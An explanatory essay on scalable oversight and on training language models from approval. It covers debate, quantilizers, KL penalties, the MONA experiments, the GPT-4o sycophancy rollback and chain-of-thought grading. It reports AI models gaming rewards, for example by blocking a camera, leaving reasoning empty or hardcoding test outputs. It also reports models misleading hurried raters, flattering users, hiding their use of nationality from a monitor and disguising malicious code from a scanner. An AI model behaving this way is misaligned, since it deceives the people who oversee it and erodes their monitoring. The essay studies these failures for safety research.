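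A division is stable if small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole claim. A proof with 1,000 essential steps is unstable. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats the steps as independent, his estimates imply that the whole proof is only about 37% likely to be right, although he is almost correct about every step. An argument with several independent lines of support would survive such small errors. Alice needs only one stable argument, but some true claims may not have one that she can find in a reasonable time. The method then rejects those claims, so instability makes debate less useful but doesn't make it accept false claims.

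An early version of the theorem defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main proof wrong. According to the July 2026 version, three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each part separately.

The result covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone with access to human judgements could check in a reasonable time. It assumes that training has found good strategies for the game and doesn't show that it will. The aim is for the AI to answer almost all questions from its training distribution correctly, so it could still contain a hidden planner that gives a wrong answer only on a very rare question.

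*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether the second AI is necessary. It adapts interactive proofs, in which a single prover answers a checker's questions, to problems that involve human judgement. Both the prover and the checker are supposed to be efficient, as in the 2023 work. If such proofs cover enough realistic tasks, developers wouldn't need to train an opponent that is good at finding faults.

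### How far behind can the overseer be?

These theorems assume an honest debater that can match its opponent and a judge who gets the final small question right. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures what happens when the two sides are unequal. The study treats oversight as a game and gives each player an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below their opponent has an expected score of about 9%. The study then considers a process much like iterated amplification, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

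With a gap of 400 points in general ability, this process succeeded 51.7% of the time when the oversight game was debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates fell further when the system under oversight was stronger. These figures combine a theoretical model with scores in four games, so they are weak evidence about how often a real training programme would succeed. *The Oversight Game* describes a similar pattern in earlier work, where weak language models could judge strong ones in some settings but not when the gap was too large.

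Iterated amplification is supposed to keep this gap from opening, because the overseer always has many copies of the latest model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on a similar idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. They expect oversight to get harder as the gap in ability widens, so they want AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. This "amplified oversight" is the first step in their plan for preventing misalignment. Developers would then use the better oversight to train the model and identify situations that need more oversight. They assume that abilities won't jump suddenly when developers add a little more computing power or research effort.

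One of their examples of misalignment is an AI that gives confident answers which survive human scrutiny, although it knows they are wrong. To prevent this, amplified oversight would have to solve the informed oversight problem. Google DeepMind also treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training the model against the monitor, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour. Dai had the same worry about training and flawed evaluations, and this precaution would keep at least one evaluation out of training.

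One critic said that amplified oversight seems to assume alignment from the start, since someone has to give the judge or the debaters the goal of finding the truth. In theory, debaters don't need that goal. They only have to try to win, because the rules are supposed to make honesty the winning strategy. But an AI judge's ratings still have to be right for the rules to work. The same critic asked how debate would apply to an agent that acts over a long period without writing a complete plan first. Developers could stop the agent for a debate before each important action, but every debate would slow it down, and someone would have to decide which actions were important.

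## Seeking approval while staying close to an imitation

Wei Dai worried that a system trained enough on approval will find any flaw in the overseer's judgement. One remedy Christiano suggested, penalising the system for straying from an imitator, is a compromise between imitation and seeking approval. Developers start with an imitator they can feasibly train and optimise only a little for the overseer's rating. The imitator can then be less capable than the finished system, and the overseer's judgement doesn't have to withstand an unlimited search for flaws. Whether this is safe depends on what counts as "a little" and how faithfully the imitator copies the person.

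### Sampling from the best-rated actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a simple version called the *quantilizer*. As described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it picks at random from the top few per cent of some distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. If an imitator supplies the distribution, the quantilizer keeps the imitator's highest-rated actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of its probability. It then samples from these in proportion to the imitator's probabilities. With $q$ at 1 it imitates, and as $q$ approaches 0 it takes the best-rated action the imitator could take.

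Suppose an AI answers complaints by imitating a clerk. Of its replies, 60% only apologise, 30% offer a partial refund, 9% give a full refund and 1% make a false promise. The overseer rates these replies 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, because the false promise sounds best. An agent that maximises the rating always makes the false promise. A quantilizer with $q$ at 0.1 gives a full refund 90% of the time and makes the false promise 10% of the time.

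That is ten times as often as the imitator, and it is the worst that can happen at this $q$. Write $D(a)$ for the imitator's probability of an action, $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's, and $c(a) \ge 0$ for the harm the action does. Sampling from a fraction $q$ of the distribution makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

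The guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee if we know only that the imitator does little harm. A method that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is for the imitator would do worse if all the harm came from that action.

If the imitator causes a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, that bound allows one expected disaster, so it gives no protection, while the imitator would have about a 1% chance of causing one. To get the quantilizer's chance down to 1%, developers would need an imitator that causes a disaster at most once in 100 million decisions. As with the asking imitator, the increases multiply if a disaster takes several unlikely actions in a row, so a sequence of three can become a million times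 as likely.

The agent could apply $q$ once to a whole sequence of actions, which limits the increase for the sequence to $1/q$. But the best 1% of the clerk's possible months are probably not much better than an average month, so this loses much of the benefit. *Quantilal control for finite mdps* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the costs of different decisions are independent, and gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

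### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee also assumes that the rating misses harms but not large benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats an action's true value as its rating plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part isn't too bad on average when people act. Large hidden benefits can cancel out large hidden harms in that average. For example, the clerk might sometimes offend a customer badly and sometimes spot a fraud. A quantilizer could still offend customers but no longer spot fraud, because the rating reflects neither. Carey proves that if hidden harms and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

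He tested quantilizers on three games with flawed rewards. In one, the player had to drive a car out of a valley, but the reward was for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the reward was for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, an RL agent exploited the flaw and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the car and pinball games.

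The pinball result is awkward because pinball was the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, but Carey had to approximate one by training on the best-rated demonstrations. He had 380 pinball games to learn from, and the best 1% is about four. A small $q$ can therefore require many demonstrations, even though the method is supposed to reduce the number needed.

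A quantilizer also has little ability to do things the imitator would almost never do. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If the imitator would find a solution once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs $q$ near one in a billion to find it reliably. At that $q$, the bound also allows a harmful action to become a billion times as likely.

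### Taking the best of several samples

For a moderate $q$, developers can get a similar effect without further training by drawing $n$ answers from the imitator and using the one with the highest rating. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the $n$, so the probability of choosing it is at most $n$ times the probability that the imitator gives it in a single draw. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$.

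We can also calculate how far it moves from the imitator. Suppose there are no ties, and let $u$ be the fraction of the imitator's answers that rate below a given one. For the best of $n$, the probability density of $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single sample. The divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 3.6 nats for $n = 100$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this as an upper limit. The true figure can be much lower if the imitator has few possible answers. If it already gives the best answer half the time, best-of-100 gives that answer almost always, and the divergence is only about $\ln 2$, or 0.69. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes better estimates for such cases, based on the probability of the answer actually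 chosen.

A limit on divergence from the imitator protects people much less than a limit on how much likelier each action can become. Best-of-100 sampling raises the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000. Another agent could stay within the same divergence of 3.6 nats and cause the disaster about 31% of the time, if it otherwise copied the imitator.

The method multiplies the work per answer by $n$, which is practical for 100 samples but not for a billion. For larger numbers, developers would have to train a model to do the same thing directly. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, described training a quantilizer as an open problem.

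### A penalty for straying

In practice, developers usually train the model to maximise its rating minus a KL penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the imitator, $\pi$ the agent and $r(a)$ the rating, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the agent closer to the imitator. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

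Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the agent and the divergence in the second is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by an amount that grows exponentially with the rating.

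The table compares the three methods on the clerk's replies.

| Reply | Rating | Imitator | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | Best of 10 | KL penalty, $\beta=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 0.5 | 60% | 0% | under 1% | 27% |
| Partial refund | 0.7 | 30% | 0% | 34% | 37% |
| Full refund | 0.9 | 9% | 90% | 56% | 30% |
| False promise | 1.0 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 6% |

The KL penalty looks safest here only because the ratings stop at 1. If the overseer's model mistakenly rated the false promise 2, the agent with the KL penalty would make that promise about 90% of the time. The other two columns wouldn't change, because quantilizers and best-of-$n$ use only the order of the ratings. When ratings are between 0 and 1, the KL penalty makes no action more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as under imitation, but without a limit on the ratings there is no such bound. Setting $\beta$ to about 0.22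 gives the familiar factor of 100.

The penalty has to apply to the agent's whole distribution over actions. *When to use quantilization* warns about agents that add a bonus for human-like actions to the rating, then always take the action with the highest total. The rating may be badly wrong for that action, and its probability has risen to 100%. An agent with a KL penalty avoids this by spreading its choices.

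In language models, the penalty applies to each token, a word or piece of a word. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rating usually arrives at the end of the answer, while the penalty depends on how much likelier the agent made each token than the reference model did. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a way to approximate the same policy without training. The method draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the rating. Its divergence from that policy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

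### When the imitator is only an approximation

All these limits are relative to the imitator, but we care about how the system compares with the person. In the earlier example, the clerk sends a refund to the wrong account once in a million times, and the copy does so once in a hundred. A quantilizer based on the copy, with $q = 0.01$, could send every refund to the wrong account without exceeding its bound.

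Cohen and colleagues describe the general problem in their 2024 paper on RL with KL penalties. Training keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small, but together these don't limit the agent's divergence from the person. If a clerk never forges signatures and the imitator does so 1% of the time, the clerk's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the clerk is infinite.

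The paper's main theorem shows that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. The imitator gives a starting weight to every program that might describe the person, and halves that weight for each extra bit of length. Any program that predicts the person well has a variant with an added instruction to pursue nearly the highest possible reward once some event $E$ has happened. Until $E$ first happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data from before then can change their relative weight.

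Suppose the added instruction takes $\Delta$ bits. These must describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for, with a fixed number of bits for the search itself. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the idea that the person will now start maximising the reward. An agent that does exactly that has a divergence from the imitator of at most

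$$\ln \frac{1}{2^{-\Delta}} = \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}$$

for the rest of its existence. If $\Delta$ were 100, this would be about 69 nats. Spread over a million actions, it comes to 0.00007 nats each.

An imitator acting on its own would make this switch with negligible probability, but an agent trained with RL has a reason to look for it. The agent can also copy the imitator until something new happens, keeping its whole allowance for afterwards. Collecting more data hardly helps, because the next new event then only has to be slightly more complicated. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

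This is dangerous only if getting nearly maximal reward requires something bad, such as seizing control of the reward, and the agent is clever enough to do it. The size of $\Delta$ also matters, because an ordinary penalty could still prevent the switch if $\Delta$ were a million bits. Nobody has measured $\Delta$ for a real model, and Cohen and colleagues admit that the part describing how much reward to aim for is hard to interpret.

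Choosing another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, is worse than limiting KL divergence even with a perfect imitator, because the agent moves probability only to actions that maximise the reward. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

### The silent teacher

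Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy of Mixtral played a student, and an RL agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded according to how positive a small sentiment model rated the student's replies. Mixtral also served as the reference that the agent was supposed to stay close to. A fixed penalty per token for diverging from the reference was either too weak to matter once the agent found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the agent never learned one, so the researchers limited the total divergence in each conversation instead.

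With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the allowance. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of what remained. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it behaved in much the same way, but less reliably.

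An agent allowed to diverge from the reference by 10 nats can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged further from real people than from the model that imitates them. But they didn't count such conversations, so this step of the argument is a guess.

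GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the one allowed 10 nats of divergence 84.7% of the time, and over the one allowed 20 nats 88.7% of the time. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the allowance, silence was about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading.

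These results come from seven training runs on one model, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little. They show that RL can find a simple habit that is unlike human behaviour and adds little divergence. The theorem also requires that high rewards generally come from simple behaviour, which the results don't establish because silence is simple for reasons specific to silence.

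### Anything I might never do

Cohen and colleagues' solution is to measure distance from the asking imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. As long as the true model is among these, $\nu(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action, where $\nu$ is the cautious imitator and $\mu$ the person. A smaller number in the denominator makes the divergence larger, so

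$$D(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \ge D(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

An agent that stays close to the cautious imitator must be at least as close to the person. The forging clerk's copy would no longer be a problem, because if the true model assigns forgery zero probability, so does the imitator, and any agent that might forge a signature receives an infinite penalty.

However, where the plausible models disagree, there may be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator, and the agent must ask for help. The scheme therefore again needs a person on call, and it again faces the difficulty of running many models at once. Cohen and colleagues think a handful of networks might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse using so few where a catastrophe is possible. They also expect the penalty to limit how far the agent can exceed human ability.

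### Do penalties prevent over-optimisation?

When the rating comes from a learned model, more optimisation tends to help at first and then hurt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation unavoidable, because a learned rating only approximates what people want. It says a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model reduces the problem at a given distance, though training may take longer to get that far. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from bad ratings but doesn't improve them. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the rating model to be pessimistic so that an agent could maximise its ratings without a penalty, but preventing over-optimisation would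 then depend entirely on the rating model.

Some developers keep the penalty but update the reference model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically replacing the reference with the current model worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. But each replacement weakens the link to the original imitator. If each round of training reaches its best policy, ten rounds have the same result as one round with a tenth of the penalty. If one round can make an action at most 100 times as likely, ten rounds can make it up to $10^{20}$ times as likely.

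Methods for training models to reason have moved further from the original idea. *DAPO* (2025), an open training method, drops the penalty because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. It also replaces the learned rating with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer. So Cohen and colleagues' claim that all cutting-edge models have such a penalty isn't a safe assumption about current training.

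Evidence on the penalty's effect in this kind of training is mixed. *APO* (2025) reports that models reasoned better without it but did better on general tests with it. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), it made no noticeable difference to training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends it for long training runs, to keep them stable and stop the model from fitting spurious rewards, but also periodically resets the reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training collapsed without it when the reward came only at the end. Its reference was a recent snapshot of the model, so the penalty slowed each update without tying the model to an imitator.

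*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that a penalty large enough to stabilise training may barely restrain the model. Training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With ratings between 0 and 1, that coefficient would allow an action to become up to $e^{10{,}000}$ times as likely, which is no limit in practice. The model still gamed the reward by leaving its reasoning section empty and giving only an answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some outputs contained more empty sections.

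## Training language models on approval

Companies now use approval to train ordinary chatbots, though not in the form Christiano proposed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then trains it to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models. Finally, it scores the model's own answers with several reward signals and uses RL to make the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't say how much each signal counts, but says that "each one has its quirks".

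In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), having people judge every answer would take too much of their time, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict human ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person thinks it is correct, and whether the reward model gives it a high score. Training directly increases only the reward model's score. If raters often make the same mistake, the reward model can learn to make it too, and the language model can learn to exploit it.

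Christiano's agent predicts how its overseer would rate each available action and takes the best one. A chatbot doesn't need to predict ratings when it answers, because past ratings have already shaped its behavior. The timing of the rating can also differ. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. Christiano's overseer would rate each command before the agent ran it, and could object to deleting the backups. A developer who rated only the finished work would see a lower bill and give a high score. RL would then credit every step that led to that score, including the deletion.

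For a single chat answer the difference is smaller, because the rater usually reads the answer before anyone acts on it. Google DeepMind's MONA method trains on one step at a time. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post by the MONA researchers, calls the method "pretty similar" to training on human ratings, since people typically rate one response at a time. But real raters often have a few minutes to think, rather than the few hours Christiano imagined for an overseer.

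### What a few minutes of judgement reward

Wen and colleagues tested how well people can judge a model's work in a limited time, before and after the model is trained with reinforcement learning. One 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

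For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for the problem. These rewards correlated with human ratings (0.59) almost as strongly as the raters' scores correlated with each other (0.63).

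The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Rater error, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
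| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so they had become more convincing without getting better at the task. In the first case, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time about questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

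The raters spent slightly longer on the programs after RL (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests of their own, so they weren't simply trying less hard. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got better at the task, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The trouble therefore seems to come from the flaws in the reward, not from RL itself.

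The study also supports Dai's point that a model can mislead its overseer without planning to. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the models in this study. A detector that catches deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that became persuasive through ordinary training.

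These models are small and old by now, and the raters worked alone. The result is good evidence that hasty ratings can train a model to be persuasive rather than correct, but much weaker evidence about current models or about raters with the AI assistants that amplification would give them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, a widely used product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

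The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and didn't measure how much each change contributed.

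Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would do well in the trial too. OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems like this even when user trials look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy.

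OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted by the software developer Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Users give a thumbs-up to what they like now, whereas Christiano's overseer is supposed to judge what will turn out well.

In 2025, Liang and others proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters simulated outcomes of an AI's actions. Farquhar and colleagues think this is risky for very capable systems because it gives up the protection of rating actions in advance. They would keep outcomes out of the rating and find other ways to reduce sycophancy.

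### How MONA changes the objective

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, but the overseer who supplies the ratings is supposed to look ahead. If $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, ordinary RL favours the action that maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

MONA favours the action that maximises

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

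where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will improve later prospects. An action gets credit for its future usefulness only through this forecast. If it later leads to a high reward that the overseer didn't foresee, that reward is not passed back.

In Farquhar and colleagues' first test setting, an agent reads a description of a programming problem and writes tests for a solution, then writes a program and earns a reward for passing those tests. A rater scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they are thorough. Suppose the rater gives both easy and thorough tests a score of 1, and the agent's program would pass all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary RL without discounting, easy tests earn a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and thorough tests earn 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the agent learns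 to write easy tests. Under MONA, the first step is trained only on the rater's score, which is 1 in both cases, so the agent has no reason to make the tests either easier or more thorough.

The experiment's results matched this prediction. Agents trained with ordinary RL got higher scores on their own tests and lower scores on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA agents looked worse during training but wrote better programs. Both kinds of agent had tried writing easy tests, but only ordinary RL reinforced the habit. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already so good at coding that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

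In the second setting, the loan task, the agent wrote the summary and made the decision. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary RL, the agent made almost perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply, which shows that it was using nationality anyway. With MONA, performance was close to 70% and didn't depend on nationality.

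The third setting is a small grid with a hole and two blocks. The agent is supposed to push only one block into the hole. Each block in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a block falling in. If the agent pushes one block in after 10 steps, it scores 0.90. If it first pushes a block in front of the camera and then gets both blocks into the hole in 25 steps, it scores 1.75. Agents trained with ordinary RL learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA didn't. Even when training started with an agent that already blocked the camera, MONA removed the behavior.

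Farquhar and colleagues designed these settings to make gaming easy to produce and see, so the settings give little evidence of how often it would arise elsewhere. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both methods produced safe agents. The researchers also tried an auction between several agents, but the results were inconclusive.

### When the overseer can't see far enough

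Like Christiano's agent, a MONA agent can outdo its overseer, but only with actions the overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be very unlikely to produce AlphaGo's 37th move, because good players thought the move was a mistake.

The researchers tested weaker foresight in the camera game by adding random errors to the forecasts. With larger errors, the agent that looked only one step ahead did the task less reliably. Counting rewards a few steps ahead in training improved performance, but an agent that looked too far ahead learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate distance worked well without any gaming. In a real task, though, developers would have to find that distance without being able to recognise the gaming.

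The forecasts in this game also came from an unusually good source, a policy that already did the task properly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced them with forecasts from a learned model. In the data released from the original study, ordinary RL blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA with exact forecasts never blocked the camera and succeeded in 99.9%. Heath's best agent with learned forecasts also never blocked the camera, but it succeeded in only 11.9% of games.

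This could mean imperfect approval is safe but makes agents much less useful. But Heath trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his results come from a single run. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His forecasts also came from two models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. To train the second, someone has to label examples of cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating.

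### Better forecasts can bring the problem back

If the overseer's forecasts are poor, developers may want to give the overseer more information about the future. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this can gradually turn MONA back into ordinary RL. In their safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task. This rules out many good actions, so they usually prefer an overseer who judges how useful the action would be if the agent continued, without seeing what the agent then does.

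An overseer could instead finish the task in a realistic simulator and base the rating on the result. The agent then gains by nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing a scheme, much as the summaries nudged the frozen loan model. If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives resemble those of ordinary RL. If the overseer waits for the real result and passes it back, MONA becomes ordinary RL.

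Expert forecasts are a harder case. The post in which Farquhar and colleagues introduced MONA allows the overseer to consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, but *MONA three month later* says that the human must not use a highly accurate predictor of this kind and then rate the outcome. In the loan task, traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the hidden signal that the monitor was supposed to prevent.

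The same thing could happen in iterated amplification, where copies of the model help the overseer. If the copies predict that a summary will lead to accurate decisions but their predictions don't include how, the accuracy of those predictions makes the rating worse. The overseer has to find out why an action is likely to succeed, as informed oversight requires.

### What can go wrong in one step

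MONA doesn't prevent an agent from getting immediate approval for something it shouldn't do. A flattering answer needs only one step, so MONA wouldn't have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy. In the programming task, some agents wrote programs that simply listed the expected result for each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs, which they could do only because they had noticed the problem.

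Farquhar and colleagues say that each step should be too small for an agent to do unacceptable harm in it. They admit that nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than people. Smaller steps also require more ratings. When a commenter asked how MONA would work for an agent that uses a computer, one of the researchers suggested that a step might contain around 100 clicks or similar actions. A task of 10,000 clicks would then need 100 ratings instead of 10,000, but the overseer would have to judge 100 clicks at a time.

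The commenter also worried that the agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. The researcher thought this unlikely for an agent less capable than a human. If the overseer approves of a click on the wrong link, they can look at the history at the next step and approve of going back. The agent would waste some time but still book the restaurant. This argument is plausible for mistakes that soon become obvious and are easy to undo, but less so for the loan summaries, which looked fine to the monitor throughout.

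Even if the overseer judges every step sensibly, the steps that look best might happen to lead to a bad outcome. An agent might also have acquired its own goal from other training. It could then use a single approved action to commit its later self to that goal. MONA doesn't reward this, but that may not stop an agent that already has the goal and is secretly planning for it.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most gaming and MONA usually lowers the measured reward. The commenter who had asked about computer use also asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. One of the researchers replied that gaming over several steps was still rare. It is therefore hard to persuade developers to adopt MONA on competitive grounds, because they can measure the drop in reward but their measurements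 miss some of the failures MONA prevents.

### Should graders read the reasoning?

Some current models write a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI says in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it uses reinforcement learning to train such models to reason. Developers then have to decide whether to rate the reasoning as well as the answer.

Christiano wanted an overseer to approve of an agent's thinking as well as its actions. OpenAI, by contrast, says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning in a model's chain of thought (CoT) during RL, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*. It does this to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor, an automated system that reads it and flags anything suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model's reasoning may reveal things that training discourages in its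 answers, such as an intent to misbehave.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. In their example, an agent that earns money through a computer starts sending out malicious code, and a scanner catches it. If developers then train the agent on the scanner's verdict using ordinary RL, it may learn to disguise the code rather than stop sending it.

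Keeping models' reasoning away from graders has proved difficult. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded some of the reasoning of released models during their training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the graders are language models whose scores help to set the reward. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, had also found that RL at the scale then in use didn't seem to make models much harder to monitor.

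Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to keep it honest. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so hiding the information was easier to learn through RL than stating it. If they are right, a model could learn to conceal its reasons even if no grader had ever penalised it for stating them.

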